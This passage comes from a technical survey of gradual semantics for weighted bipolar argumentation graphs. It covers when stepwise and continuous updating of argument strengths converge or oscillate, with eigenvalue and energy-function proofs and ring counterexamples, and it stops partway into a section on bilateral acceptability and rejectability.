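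Damping by a fixed factor only raises the number of copies needed for oscillation. In direct aggregation, each step on the two-group graph multiplies the distance from the fixed lead by $-2k/\delta$. This multiplier reaches −1 when the in-degree $2k$ equals $\delta$, which is where the convergence guarantee ends. Mossakowski and Neuhaus give this as an example, but they print a base score of 3/4 for both groups, which would leave no gap to oscillate. The example works with base scores of 3/4 and 1/4. At higher in-degrees the swings grow without limit, because nothing bounds the strengths.

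Theorem 20 doesn't directly cover rules that aggregate attack and support separately. *Aggregative Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Munro, Bloch and Lesot, 2026) proposes a family of such rules for cases where attackers and supporters should play different roles. These rules compute one number for all attackers and another for all supporters, then combine both with the base score. Mossakowski and Neuhaus had mentioned this design as an example of a semantics outside their two-stage scheme. Using three stages doesn't by itself prevent oscillation. DF-QuAD can also be computed this way, with separate products for attack and support, and it fails to converge on a graph of two arguments. Whether a three-stage rule converges on cyclic graphs therefore depends on how steep its functions are.

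### The in-degree limits are exact

Convergence guarantees based on in-degree describe the worst case, and for the four semantics that handle support, oscillation can begin as soon as those guarantees no longer apply.

| Semantics | Always settles up to in-degree | Can oscillate at in-degree | Base scores of the two groups in an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 1, if base scores lie strictly between 0 and 1 | 2 | any two unequal scores |
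| Quadratic energy | 1 | 2 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| MLP-based | 4 | 5 | 0.4 and 0.3 |
| Euler-based | 4 | 5 | 0.25 and 0.15 |

The MLP-based rule is guaranteed to converge up to in-degree 4, one higher than the slope test gives. The test's factor at in-degree 4 is exactly 1, but the rule's slope reaches its maximum of 1/4 at only one point, so each update still brings any two different lists of strengths closer together. This is enough for convergence because the set of possible strengths is closed and bounded.

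For the Euler-based semantics, Mossakowski and Neuhaus give a counterexample at in-degree 6, with three arguments in each group and base scores of 0.5 and 0.4. The example barely meets their condition, since the first update takes the groups to 0.453 and 0.455. The swings then grow slowly until the groups alternate between (0.586, 0.326) and (0.390, 0.552). This left the case of in-degree 5 undecided.

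A graph where support outweighs attack tests this rule better than the standard two-group graph, because the Euler-based function is steeper there. In the standard graph, attack and support nearly cancel, and when the aggregate is 0 the slope is at most about 0.172, so five times the slope is still below 1. A suitable graph has two groups of four arguments, where each argument has one attacker from its own group and all four members of the other group as supporters. With base scores of 0.25 and 0.15, the groups end up alternating between about (0.83, 0.16) and (0.22, 0.79).

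The MLP-based example has two groups of three arguments. Each argument attacks the other two in its group and supports all three in the other group. The strengths in group A end up oscillating between about 0.85 and 0.15. No argument attacks itself in either example.

### How often updating fails on random graphs

These graphs were built to oscillate, so they don't show how common oscillation is. In *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation*, Rapberger, Russo, Rago and Toni measured how often it occurs in 1,440 randomly generated frameworks. In assumption-based argumentation, the basic units are assumptions, and rules derive further statements from sets of them. A set attacks an assumption if the rules derive that assumption's contrary from the set, and supports it if they derive the assumption itself. In 480 of the frameworks, the rules never derived an assumption, so they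 had attacks but no supports.

The experiments compared a proposed method with a baseline. The proposed method updates the assumptions directly and takes the strength of an attacking or supporting set to be either the product of its members' strengths or the smallest of them. The baseline turns every derivation into a separate argument and runs an ordinary gradual semantics on the resulting graph. Both methods were tested with DF-QuAD and with quadratic energy, using base scores that were either all 0.5 or drawn at random. A run counted as converged if every strength changed by less than 0.001 in each of the last five updates, with a limit of 5,000 updates.

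The direct method converged in 73–95% of runs and the baseline in 53–95%, depending on the settings. Runs that converged usually took no more than a few dozen updates. Part of the difference may come from computing time rather than oscillation, because 89 baseline runs hit the ten-minute limit during updating, compared with 10 for the direct method.

With the direct method, DF-QuAD converged in at least 90% of runs under every setting. Quadratic energy converged least often when a set's strength was the minimum of its members' strengths and all base scores were 0.5. Between 53% and 78% of those runs converged, depending on the framework's size and structure, and larger frameworks converged less often. When a set's strength was the product of its members' strengths instead, at least 98% of runs converged from the same base scores.

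It may seem odd that DF-QuAD did better, since its guarantee ends at in-degree 1 and it swings more violently on the smallest two-group graph. But the two rules respond very differently to extra arguments, as the two-group graph with base scores of 0.6 and 0.4 shows:

| Semantics | One argument per group | Ten arguments per group |
|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | swings between (1, 0) and (0, 1) | settles at (0.597, 0.403) |
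| Quadratic energy | settles at (0.584, 0.416) | swings between (0.996, 0.004) and (0.006, 0.994) |

DF-QuAD multiplies the numbers $1-s_j$. With ten attackers and ten supporters of middling strength, both products are close to 0, and a small change in one strength hardly affects them. Quadratic energy adds the strengths, so the same small change in every argument has ten times the effect on the sum. Random frameworks with many rules give assumptions many attackers and supporters, which favours DF-QuAD. Multiplying strengths within a set probably helps quadratic energy similarly, because the sets become weak and the rule barely responds to small sums.

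Random base scores made DF-QuAD converge less often and quadratic energy more often. The slope test fits the result for DF-QuAD, whose influence function is least steep at a base score of 0.5. But quadratic energy's influence function is also least steep there, so the slope cannot explain why random scores made it converge more often. Rapberger and colleagues suggest that the trade-off between open-mindedness and conservativeness may contribute.

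Neither rule was safer on every framework. In one example, DF-QuAD settled smoothly while quadratic energy kept oscillating. In another, quadratic energy settled quickly, but DF-QuAD was still oscillating after 5,000 updates.

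## Continuous updating: replacing steps with gradual change

Stepwise updating overshoots because each argument's strength jumps straight to its new value while the strengths that determine that value are also changing. In 2018 Potyka proposed changing the strengths gradually, so that each one keeps adjusting to the others.

### Three forces on each strength

Potyka (2018), in *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems*, compares an argument's strength to an object with three forces acting on it. Attackers push it towards 0, supporters push it towards 1, and something like gravity pulls it back to its base score. For quadratic energy, with $\alpha_i$ again the supporters' total strength minus the attackers', the rate of change is

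$$\frac{ds_i}{dt}=(\beta_i-s_i)+(1-\beta_i)\,h(\alpha_i)-\beta_i\,h(-\alpha_i),\qquad h(x)=\frac{\max(x,0)^2}{1+\max(x,0)^2}.$$

The first term pulls the strength back to the base score, and gets stronger the further the strength has moved from it. The second term is the upward push, which is zero unless support outweighs attack and cannot exceed $1-\beta_i$, the distance from the base score to 1. The third is the downward push, which is zero unless attack outweighs support and cannot exceed $\beta_i$. Attack and support offset each other in $\alpha_i$ before either push is calculated, so at most one push acts at any time.

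In the original jobs debate, where U does not affect the arguments acting on it, U has a base score of 0.5 and an aggregate of 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.6. This gives a constant downward push of 0.132, so U initially falls at a rate of 0.132 per unit of time. When U reaches 0.4, the pull back towards its base score is 0.1 and the rate has dropped to 0.032. The push and pull balance at 0.368, the strength that the stepwise formula gives in a single update. U covers about 63% of the remaining distance to this value in each unit of time.

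On a cycle, the influences on an argument change over time, and plotting the strengths against time can help explain the result. In Potyka's investor example, the argument for selling first gains a little strength because it has support from an expert's claim that the company will have to cut its research. But attackers weaken the expert's claim. At about time 0.5, the argument for buying becomes as strong as that claim, and the argument for selling starts to decline.

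The pull back to the base score distinguishes this model from an earlier attempt to borrow from biology. Barringer, Gabbay and Woods (2012), in *Temporal, numerical and meta-level dynamics in argumentation networks*, treat loops of arguments as small ecologies of predators and prey. They mention the Lotka–Volterra equations, the classic differential equations for such populations, but calculate the strengths in loops step by step. In one version, two arguments attack each other simultaneously, and each attack reduces its target's current strength. With initial strengths of 0.5 and attacks that pass on half of the attacker's strength, both arguments fall from 0.5 to 0.375 to 0.305 and eventually to 0, because nothing restores their strength. If each attack acts on the initial strength instead, both settle at 0.4.

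Barringer and colleagues also point out that the analogy with ecology does not extend to oscillation, which is ordinary in populations but a problem in arguments, because people want a steady answer about how strong an argument is. For readers interested only in argumentation, they recommend assuming a steady state and solving the equations directly.

### The general recipe

Any stepwise semantics has a continuous version. With $F$ as its update map, each strength moves towards its updated value at a speed equal to the gap between them:

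$$\frac{ds_i}{dt}=F_i(s)-s_i,\qquad s_i(0)=\beta_i .$$

For quadratic energy, this is the equation above with its terms regrouped. Strengths cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, because a strength of 0 cannot fall and a strength of 1 cannot rise.

Proposition 4.1 in Potyka's 2018 technical report shows that the equations this recipe produces have exactly one solution, so the base scores determine the whole trajectory. The proof requires only a limit on how steep the update map is, which all five formulas satisfy. An earlier version required the slope to change smoothly, which excluded DF-QuAD because its slope jumps when attack and support balance. To get round this, the 2018 tutorial suggested squaring the strengths inside DF-QuAD's products.

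Second, if the trajectory settles, it does so at a fixed point of the original semantics, because the rates of change must go to zero and they are zero only where $F(s)=s$. Third, on an acyclic graph the continuous and stepwise versions converge to the same strengths. Arguments without incoming edges stay at their base scores, the arguments they attack or support approach constant values, and so on through the graph. The one-pass calculation is still better there because it finishes after a finite number of operations, while the continuous version only approaches the final strengths.

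The fourth part says that if the update map is a contraction and the trajectory settles, the stepwise and continuous versions reach the same limit. The second condition is unnecessary because it follows from the first. If the argument furthest from its fixed-point value is at distance $m$, and the map has contraction factor $\lambda < 1$, then the argument's updated value is at most $\lambda m$ from the fixed point. The argument therefore approaches the fixed point at a speed of at least $(1-\lambda)m$, so the largest distance shrinks to zero at least as fast as $e^{-(1-\lambda)t}$.

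None of the four parts guarantees that the trajectory settles on every cyclic graph. Potyka suggests, without claiming a proof, that whenever stepwise updating converges, the continuous version converges to the same strengths. This is true if both versions converge and there is only one fixed point, but it can fail if there are several. Suppose that, under DF-QuAD, arguments M and N each have a base score of 0 and support each other. Argument P, with a base score of 0.5, supports both, and argument Q, with a base score of 1, attacks P.

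In the first step, P's support raises M and N to 0.5, while Q's attack reduces P to 0. From then on, M and N only copy each other's strength, so they stay at 0.5. In continuous time, P's strength decays as $0.5e^{-t}$, and the shared strength $s$ of M and N rises at the rate $(1-s)$ times P's strength, converging to $1-e^{-0.5}\approx0.393$. Both results are fixed points because, once P's strength is 0, M and N keep any strength they share.

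### Ordinary updating as a very coarse approximation

For most cyclic graphs the equations have no solution in closed form, so a computer has to approximate it. The simplest way is Euler's method, which works out the current rates of change, follows them for a short time $\delta$, and repeats:

$$s\;\leftarrow\;s+\delta\,\big(F(s)-s\big)=(1-\delta)\,s+\delta F(s).$$

With a step size of $\delta=1$, the old strengths drop out and the update becomes $s\leftarrow F(s)$, which is simultaneous updating. Smaller steps average the old and new strengths with weights, as Misra and colleagues do in GRASP. Stepwise updating is therefore a very coarse way of solving the continuous model. It calculates each rate once and holds it constant for a whole unit of time, however much the other strengths change meanwhile. Potyka attributes the failures to this coarseness. Too large a step can jump from the true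 trajectory to one that belongs to different starting values, and the calculation can end up jumping back and forth between the two.

The smallest two-group graph from the discussion of oscillation shows how small the steps must be. Its two arguments $a$ and $b$ have base scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and under DF-QuAD a full update turns a lead of $d$ for $a$ into $0.8-1.8d$. In continuous time the lead therefore changes at the rate

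$$\frac{dd}{dt}=(0.8-1.8d)-d=0.8-2.8d .$$

This equation does have a simple solution, in which the strength of $a$ at time $t$ is $0.643+0.257e^{-2.8t}$. The strength falls smoothly from 0.9 towards the fixed point at 0.643 without passing it.

Euler's method multiplies the distance from the fixed point by $1-2.8\delta$ at each step. The distance shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so the step size must satisfy

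$$\delta<\frac{2}{2.8}\approx0.71 .$$

Potyka plots this graph for four step sizes, some smaller than the limit and some larger. The factors and long-run strengths below follow from the formulas.

| Step size | Factor per step | Strength of $a$ in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.8 | alternates between 1 and 0 |
| 0.9 | −1.52 | alternates between 0.877 and 0.287 |
| 0.8 | −1.24 | alternates between 0.817 and 0.427 |
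| 0.5 | −0.4 | settles at 0.643 |

Reducing the step size from 1 to 0.8 makes the swings smaller but does not end them. At 0.5, they die out within a few steps. Below $1/2.8\approx0.36$, the factor is positive and the calculation no longer overshoots.

For other base scores the limit is $2/(2+D)$, where $D$ is the difference between them. This is never below two thirds, so a step size of 0.5 always works on this graph. Graphs that amplify changes more strongly need smaller steps. With ten arguments in each group, base scores of 0.6 and 0.4, and quadratic energy, a full update multiplies small distances from the fixed point by about −7.1, so the step size has to be below about 0.25.

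In practice, Potyka recommends the classical Runge–Kutta method instead of Euler's method. It evaluates the rates at several points within each step, and halving the step size typically cuts the error by a factor of 16. For quadratic energy, Potyka considers a step size of 0.01 safe and suggests repeating the calculation with 0.005 to check that the results stay the same. Smaller steps require more evaluations of the rates, each of which takes time proportional to the number of arguments and edges.

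Smaller steps don't change the open-mindedness of the semantics, but damping does. In the two-group example, smaller steps leave the final strength of $a$ at 0.643, whereas damping DF-QuAD by dividing its aggregate by 1.9 moves it to 0.705.

### A test near a fixed point

The same reasoning applies to any graph whose update map has a derivative at the fixed point. Let $J$ be the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in argument $i$'s updated value per unit change in argument $j$'s strength. If the strengths differ from the fixed point by a vector of small amounts $e$, one full update changes this difference to approximately $Je$.

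Some patterns of error keep their shape under $J$ and only change in size. The factor by which $J$ multiplies such a pattern is an eigenvalue of the matrix, written $\mu$ here. An eigenvalue can also be a complex number, in which case the pattern rotates: the arguments take turns being too high and too low. The three ways of updating treat a pattern with eigenvalue $\mu$ as follows:

- A full step multiplies it by $\mu$, so it dies out if $|\mu|<1$, that is, if $\mu$ lies inside the unit circle in the complex plane.
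- An Euler step of size $\delta$ multiplies it by $1-\delta+\delta\mu$.
- Continuous updating multiplies it by $e^{(\mu-1)t}$ over a time $t$, so it dies out if the real part of $\mu$ is below 1.

If all patterns die out, the strengths return to the fixed point after any small disturbance. If even one pattern grows, almost any disturbance eventually drives the strengths away from it.

The Euler condition connects the other two, and holds when the eigenvalues lie inside a circle of radius $1/\delta$ whose rightmost point is 1. At $\delta=1$ this is the unit circle. As the step size shrinks, the circle grows to the left and in the limit fills the whole region where the real part is below 1. In the two-group example the decisive eigenvalue is −1.8, so the condition fails at a step size of 0.8, where the circle reaches only to −1.5, and holds at 0.5, where it reaches to −3.

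Since the unit circle lies inside this region, if stepwise updating converges to a fixed point from nearby starting values, continuous updating does too. The reverse is not true, and the benefit of continuous updating depends on the kind of pattern.

| Eigenvalue | What the error does under full steps | Full steps | Continuous updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, below −1 | flips back and forth | grows | dies out |
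| Real, above 1 | pushes the same arguments further apart | grows | grows |
| Complex, outside the unit circle, real part below 1 | rotates | grows | dies out |
| Complex, real part above 1 | rotates | grows | grows |

Continuous updating always stops back-and-forth flipping. Under quadratic energy, the four rival answers alternate between 0.873 and 0.127 when updated in steps. The eigenvalues at their fixed point are −1.19 and 0.40. Full steps fail because −1.19 is below −1, but both eigenvalues have real parts below 1, so continuous updating takes all four rivals to 0.404.

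Continuous updating does not prevent a lopsided standoff. In the counterexample of Amgoud and colleagues, with two arguments on each side and base scores of 0.909, the eigenvalues at the even fixed point are −1.15, 1.15 and 0. Continuous updating removes the pattern associated with −1.15, in which both sides are too strong or too weak together. But 1.15 corresponds to one side being ahead, and a small lead grows however gradual the changes are, doubling about every 4.5 units in continuous time. No step size prevents this, because an eigenvalue above 1 lies outside all the circles.

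Continuous updating settles some rotating patterns but not others. The ring of three pairs from the discussion of one-at-a-time updating has the same fixed point, with all strengths at 0.366, and the same gain of 1.15 from each pair to the next. But a change passes three attacks instead of two on its way round the ring, so it returns with the opposite sign. The eigenvalues are −1.15, 0 and the complex pair $0.58\pm1.00i$. All have real parts below 1, so continuous updating settles, although full steps do not.

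A ring of an odd number $n$ of groups, each a pair or larger, stays stable in continuous time until the gain reaches $1/\cos(\pi/n)$. This limit is 2 for three groups and about 1.24 for five, and it approaches 1 as the ring gets longer. Above the limit the rotation grows, and the strengths can then oscillate endlessly in continuous time too.

The test covers only small disturbances, so it doesn't show which fixed point a distant starting point leads to. It is inconclusive in borderline cases, such as an eigenvalue of exactly 1. It also doesn't apply directly to DF-QuAD at a fixed point where some argument's attack and support balance exactly, because the slope jumps there.

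### The same fixed points as before

In continuous time, argument strengths stay constant exactly when an update would leave them unchanged. The continuous version of a semantics therefore has the same fixed points as the stepwise version. Gradual change can make a fixed point reachable, but it does not eliminate any others.

Under continuous updating with DF-QuAD, the strengths $s_X$ and $s_Y$ of the two mutual attackers with base scores of 1 both change at the rate $1-s_X-s_Y$, so their difference stays constant and their sum approaches 1. Starting from the base scores, both strengths converge to 0.5, whereas full steps would alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Starting from 0.9 and 0.3, they converge to 0.8 and 0.2. Continuous updating gives a single answer here only because the procedure specifies the starting strengths.

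An unstable fixed point can also cause a program to stop too early. Potyka's implementation stops once every strength is changing by less than 0.0001 per unit of time. Suppose two pairs of arguments attack each other under DF-QuAD, with base scores of 0.90001 in one pair and 0.9 in the other. The strengths first approach the even fixed point and change so slowly there that the program stops and reports about 0.364 for all four arguments. Had it run long enough, the small difference would have grown until the pair with the higher base scores was clearly stronger. Computing the eigenvalues at the reported strengths would reveal the instability, since one of them is about 1.14.

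## Does continuous updating always settle?

In 2018, Potyka left open whether continuous updating always settles. Nobody had found a graph on which it oscillates forever, and Potyka suspected that it never does under quadratic energy. Potyka's idea was that every strength eventually peaks, and that the swings can only shrink once all of them have peaked. A year later Potyka still knew of no counterexample, and Wang and Shen (2026), in *Convergent Semantics for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation*, describe the theory of continuous updating as largely unknown.

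Continuous updating does not always settle. It does on some large and natural families of graphs, but under the quadratic energy model, the strengths in a graph of 13 arguments can oscillate forever.

### The random benchmark

The main evidence in 2018 came from 3,000 random graphs, 100 at each of 30 sizes from 100 to 3,000 arguments. The larger graphs had tens of thousands of edges. Potyka reported that the quadratic energy model converged on many of the cyclic graphs, usually within seconds.

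Alfano and colleagues later used the same graphs for the test in which at least 95% converged. Their convergence theory covers stepwise updating, but they also added a continuous version to Attractor, Potyka's Java library, and they don't specify which version produced the 95%. The figure is for their own semantics, not quadratic energy. The remaining graphs, up to 150, may have oscillated or just needed more time.

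Random graphs are a weak test of whether continuous updating always settles, because the influences on each argument largely cancel. With about ten incoming edges per argument, half attacks and half supports, a disturbance arrives with mixed signs, so its typical effect grows with the square root of the in-degree rather than the in-degree itself. The quadratic energy model also responds weakly when attack and support nearly balance and when one side is far ahead. With random base scores, a rough estimate from random matrix theory puts all the eigenvalues at a fixed point within about 0.7 of zero, which is small enough that even full steps would settle.

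A large disturbance needs many edges that act in the same direction, which random graphs almost never have. In a random graph with 1,000 arguments and five attackers per argument, the chance that four given arguments all attack four other given arguments is about $10^{-37}$. This pattern is ordinary in a debate, where four objections can each apply to the same four related claims.

### When every attack and support is returned

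Continuous updating settles if every attack and every support is mutual and the semantics uses the plain sum. The proof uses an energy function, a single number that falls as long as any strength is changing. John Hopfield used such a function for neural networks in 1984, a year after Michael Cohen and Stephen Grossberg published a more general version.

In terms of the matrix $G$ of supports (1) and attacks (−1), the assumption is that $G_{ij}=G_{ji}$. Write $\iota_i$ for the influence function of argument $i$ with its base score filled in, so that its updated value is $\iota_i(\alpha_i)$. The inverse $\iota_i^{-1}(x)$ is the aggregate that would hold the argument at strength $x$. Now define

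$$V(s)=-\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}G_{ij}\,s_is_j+\sum_i\int_{\beta_i}^{s_i}\iota_i^{-1}(x)\,dx .$$

Because $G$ is symmetric, the first term changes at the rate $-\alpha_i$ as $s_i$ increases, and the second changes at the rate $\iota_i^{-1}(s_i)$. Multiplying by the speed of each strength, $\iota_i(\alpha_i)-s_i$, gives

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=-\sum_i\big(\alpha_i-\iota_i^{-1}(s_i)\big)\big(\iota_i(\alpha_i)-s_i\big).$$

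The two brackets always have the same sign because $\iota_i$ is increasing. If the aggregate is larger than the one that would keep the argument's strength unchanged, the updated value is above the current strength. Each product is therefore at least 0, and $V$ decreases whenever any speed is nonzero. $V$ is also bounded below, so the strengths approach the set of fixed points. If the fixed points are isolated, the strengths converge to one of them.

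For the MLP-based semantics the integral has a familiar form:

$$V(s)=\sum_i\left[s_i\ln\frac{s_i}{\beta_i}+(1-s_i)\ln\frac{1-s_i}{1-\beta_i}\right]-\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}G_{ij}\,s_is_j .$$

The bracket is the relative entropy between the strength and the base score, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. The last term adds $s_is_j$ for each pair of mutual attackers and subtracts it for each pair of mutual supporters. Continuous updating therefore moves toward a compromise between keeping strengths close to the base scores and not accepting both arguments in a pair that attack each other.

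The theorem covers the two-group graphs that Mossakowski and Neuhaus used as examples where stepwise updating fails, since every attack and support in them is mutual. Continuous updating settles on all of these graphs under rules that use sums. The theorem also covers rival answers that all attack one another, and two camps that attack each other. When two equal camps have three fixed points, the lopsided ones are local minima of the energy $V$ and the even one is a saddle point between them. Updating lowers $V$ and leads to one of the minima unless the two camps start exactly equal.

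DF-QuAD multiplies instead of adding, but the proof still works for graphs with only mutual attacks and base scores below 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the logarithm of the updated value is $\ln\beta_i$ minus the total of $-\ln(1-s_j)$ over the attackers. Replacing $s_j$ with $-\ln(1-s_j)$ then gives an energy function of the same kind. The proof covers the four-argument counterexample of Amgoud and colleagues, on which simultaneous updating alternates. If the graph also has supports, the aggregate is a difference of two products, and taking logarithms no longer turns it into a sum.

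### Rings of attacks

The energy argument fails if an attack is not mutual. The simplest such graphs are rings, where each group of arguments attacks the next group and the last attacks the first. If all members of a group have the same base score, they also have the same strength, so a ring of $n$ groups behaves like a single cycle with $n$ stages.

With an even number of groups, a rise in one group comes back round the ring as a further rise. Jovanović, Arcak and Sontag note in *A passivity-based approach to stability of spatially distributed systems* (2018) that such a loop has no stable oscillations. With an odd number, a rise comes back as a fall, and whether the strengths settle depends on the gain and the delay.

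Imagine that the strengths in one group rise and fall in a regular wave. The next group follows with a delay, which also flattens the wave: a delay of $\theta$ degrees of a full cycle leaves only $\cos\theta$ of its height. The odd number of attacks turns the wave upside down, so to arrive back in step it needs delays that add up to half a cycle. Each group then contributes a delay of $180°/n$. The wave keeps its height if

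$$\text{gain}\times\cos(180°/n)=1,$$

and grows if the left-hand side is larger than 1. This is the limit of $1/\cos(\pi/n)$ that the eigenvalue test gives.

When the gains differ from stage to stage, the fixed point is stable if their product is less than $(1/\cos(\pi/n))^n$. This is called the secant condition, because the secant is 1 divided by the cosine. Arcak (2018), in *Diagonal Stability for a Class of Interconnected Passive Systems*, credits it to Tyson and Othmer, who studied how cells regulate their enzymes. The condition is also necessary when all stages adjust at the same speed, as they do in continuous updating.

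For quadratic energy with $k$ arguments in each group, the gain of each stage is $2(ks)^2/(1+(ks)^2)$, where $s$ is the strength at the fixed point. This is always below 2, so a ring of three groups passes the test whatever its size. Longer rings can fail it:

| Groups in the ring | Gain at which the fixed point becomes unstable | Total base score per group at which this happens | Smallest group that can reach it |
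|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | never | none |
| 5 | 1.236 | 3.33 | 4 arguments |
| 7 | 1.110 | 2.51 | 3 arguments |
| 9 | 1.064 | 2.28 | 3 arguments |

### Five groups of four

Take five groups of four arguments, all with a base score of 1. At a fixed point where all strengths are equal,

$$s=\frac{1}{1+(4s)^2},$$

which gives $s\approx0.345$. There is no other fixed point. Following one group's strength once round the ring applies five decreasing functions, and their combination is also decreasing, so only one value can return to itself.

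The total attack on each argument is 1.379 and the gain is 1.31. Small rotating disturbances therefore grow at the rate

$$1.31\cos36°-1\approx+0.06$$

per unit of time. The only fixed point is unstable.

If the base scores are exactly equal, the strengths stay equal and still converge to 0.345, because the disturbance that moves all groups together dies out. If the base scores in one group are instead 0.99, then at about time 4 there is a rotating disturbance that is, to first order, roughly a quarter as large as the difference in base scores. It then grows by about 6% per unit of time and reaches full size after roughly 90 units.

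In 1990 John Mallet-Paret and Hal Smith proved that the long-run behaviour of cyclic feedback systems of this kind is no more complex than that of systems with two variables. As Jovanović and colleagues summarise the result, a bounded trajectory can approach only fixed points, a repeating cycle, or paths that connect fixed points. So a ring cannot behave chaotically, however long it is, and here the strengths approach a repeating cycle. In a numerical solution, they swing between about 0.18 and 0.59 and repeat every 8.8 units of time. Each group peaks one fifth of a period after the group two places before it, which attacks its attackers.

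Smaller steps can't remove this oscillation, because the continuous model itself oscillates. Even so, a numerical run may not show it. With a difference of only 0.0001 in one group's base scores, Potyka's program would again stop too early, at about time 5, and return 0.345 for all 20 arguments.

The ring is also a counterexample to an informal claim in Potyka's tutorial that swings must die out if a cycle contains only attacks. Potyka argues that without support, no strength can exceed its base score. This bounds the swings but doesn't force them to shrink. The claim still holds for a simple cycle of single arguments under quadratic energy, because the slope of each attack is at most 0.65, so the update map is a contraction.

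No counterexample of this kind seems to have appeared in the argumentation literature, but biologists know the same oscillation well. Elowitz and Leibler built the repressilator, a ring of three genes in a bacterium where each gene represses the next. *Novel generic models for differentiating stem cells reveal oscillatory mechanisms* gives equations for it that match a ring of arguments, just as the toggle switch matches two camps. With an exponent of 2, as in quadratic energy, each gene's gain is below 2, so a ring of three has a stable fixed point, but a ring of five can oscillate. *Limit cycles in models of circular gene networks* reports from numerical experiments that these limit cycles are stable only when the number of genes is odd.

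### Why the 2018 tests found nothing

Besides the random graphs, Potyka tested a family called Cycle($k$), designed to oscillate. It has one argument A with base score 1, and $k$ arguments B and $k$ arguments C, all with base score 0. A supports every B, every B supports every C, and every C attacks A. When A is strong, it strengthens the Bs, which strengthen the Cs, which weaken A. In Potyka's plots, the oscillations last longer for $k=10$ than for $k=3$, but they stop in both cases.

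The secant condition explains this. The loop has three stages, so its fixed point is stable as long as the gain once around the loop is below $2^3=8$. Under quadratic energy, the gain is

$$8\cdot\frac{1}{1+a^2}\cdot\frac{1}{1+(kb)^2}\cdot\frac{(kc)^2}{1+(kc)^2},$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the strengths at the fixed point. Each stage contributes a factor of 2 because of the square in the formula, and the fractions are all below 1. The gain therefore approaches 8 as $k$ grows but never reaches it.

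| $k$ | Final strength of A | Gain once around | Share of a small swing left after one full oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.536 | 1.99 | 12% |
| 10 | 0.224 | 4.81 | 51% |
| 100 | 0.047 | 7.27 | 89% |

The number 8 also occurs in Goodwin's three-substance loop, one of the oldest models of gene regulation. Only one of the loop's three stages is nonlinear, and *In vitro reconstitution of biological oscillators* notes that the loop oscillates only if that stage's exponent is greater than 8. In Cycle($k$), each of the three stages has an exponent of 2, and the product of the three exponents is 8.

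A gain below 8 guarantees only that small disturbances die out. Jovanović and colleagues give a three-stage loop whose fixed point is stable, with a gain of 7.5, but a simulation that starts a moderate distance away never settles. Their loop has an unusual response function that is flatter near the fixed point than on one side of it. For Cycle(3) and Cycle(10), Potyka's plots show that the strengths settle from the base scores.

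One more layer would have produced a counterexample. In the extended graph, the Cs support $k$ arguments D with base score 0, and the Ds, rather than the Cs, attack A. The loop now has four stages, so the limit on the gain falls to $(1/\cos45°)^4=4$, while the extra square doubles the largest possible gain to 16. With $k=3$, the gain is 3.34 and the fixed point is stable. With $k=4$, which requires only 13 arguments in total, the gain is 4.97 and small disturbances grow at a rate of about 0.06.

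With $k=10$ the gain is 9.56 and the growth rate is 0.24. In a numerical solution starting from the base scores, A keeps oscillating between values below 0.05 and values above 0.35, with a period of about seven time units. The base scores are already far from the fixed point, so the oscillation does not need a slight inequality to start it.

Even three stages can be enough for disturbances to grow if the ring has outside support. Suppose a ring has three groups of six arguments, and every argument in it has the same two supporters, which have no attackers. All base scores are 1. At the fixed point, every argument in the ring has strength 0.5, because support of 2 minus attack of $6\times0.5=3$ leaves an aggregate of −1, which halves the base score. The outside support offsets most of the attack but does not reduce its variation, so a 1% change in the attackers' strength changes the aggregate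 by 3%. The gain is 3, which is above the limit of 2, and disturbances grow at a rate of 0.5. In a debate, such a graph would represent well-supported claims that attack one another in a circle.

### Other semantics, and how far strengths can swing

Quadratic energy isn't unusually prone to this. Under DF-QuAD, the fixed point of a five-group ring becomes unstable with only three arguments per group if the base scores exceed 0.82. DF-QuAD's gain can also exceed 2, so even a three-group ring becomes unstable once each group has 11 arguments with base scores above 0.97. The MLP-based semantics needs five groups of five arguments, with base scores between about 0.88 and 0.95. Above that range, attacks change the arguments' strengths too little to sustain an oscillation.

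Under continuous updating, the weighted h-categoriser converges on every attack graph. The upper and lower bounds from stepwise updating still apply. No strength can exceed its base score, so no updated value can be below $F(\beta)$, the first lower bound. Each strength moves towards its updated value, so in the long run it cannot stay below that bound. This keeps the updated values from staying above the next upper bound, and so on. The strengths must converge if the bounds meet, which they always do for the h-categoriser. Quadratic energy also converges on the attack graphs to which the scaling proof extends.

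If a gap remains between the bounds, any oscillation stays within it. For the ring of five groups of four, the bounds are 0.067 and 0.933, and the strengths oscillate over about half of that range.

Potyka suggested in 2018 that if oscillation ever occurred, one could set a time limit, such as 30 seconds, and plot the strengths that were still changing to tell lasting oscillation from slow convergence. The range of an oscillating strength may still be informative. For example, an argument that moves between 0.8 and 0.9 is always strong. In the ring of five groups, however, each argument spends part of every period above 0.5 and part below 0.2, so the range doesn't determine whether the argument is more accepted than rejected.

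## Semantics built to settle on every graph

The max Euler-based semantics of Mossakowski and Neuhaus settles on every graph, but its argument strengths stay very close to their base scores. Zongshun Wang and Yuping Shen also ensure convergence on every graph by giving each argument two numbers instead of one. Two older schemes for attack-only graphs use one number per argument and average its old value with the new one. They always settle too, but the result depends on the starting values.

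### Acceptability and rejectability

Wang and Shen (2024), in *Bilateral Gradual Semantics for Weighted Argumentation*, began with graphs that contain only attacks. They give each argument two values: acceptability, which plays the usual role of strength, and rejectability, which measures how much criticism the argument faces. In their example, a poll compares two ways to pay for infrastructure. Raising corporate taxes has a base score of 0.6 and faces an objection with base score 0.2. Raising individual taxes has a base score of 0.8 and faces an objection with base score 0.6. Both proposals have an acceptability of 0.5, which is also their strength under the h-categoriser. But their rejectabilities are 0.167 and 0.375, which gives a cautious policymaker a reason to prefer raising corporate taxes.

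Write $a_i$ for acceptability and $r_i$ for rejectability. The simplest version counts only the strongest attacker:

$$a_i=\frac{\beta_i}{1+\max_{j\in\mathrm{Att}(i)}\frac{a_j}{1+r_j}},\qquad r_i=\frac{\max_{j\in\mathrm{Att}(i)}a_j}{1+\max_{j\in\mathrm{Att}(i)}a_j}.$$

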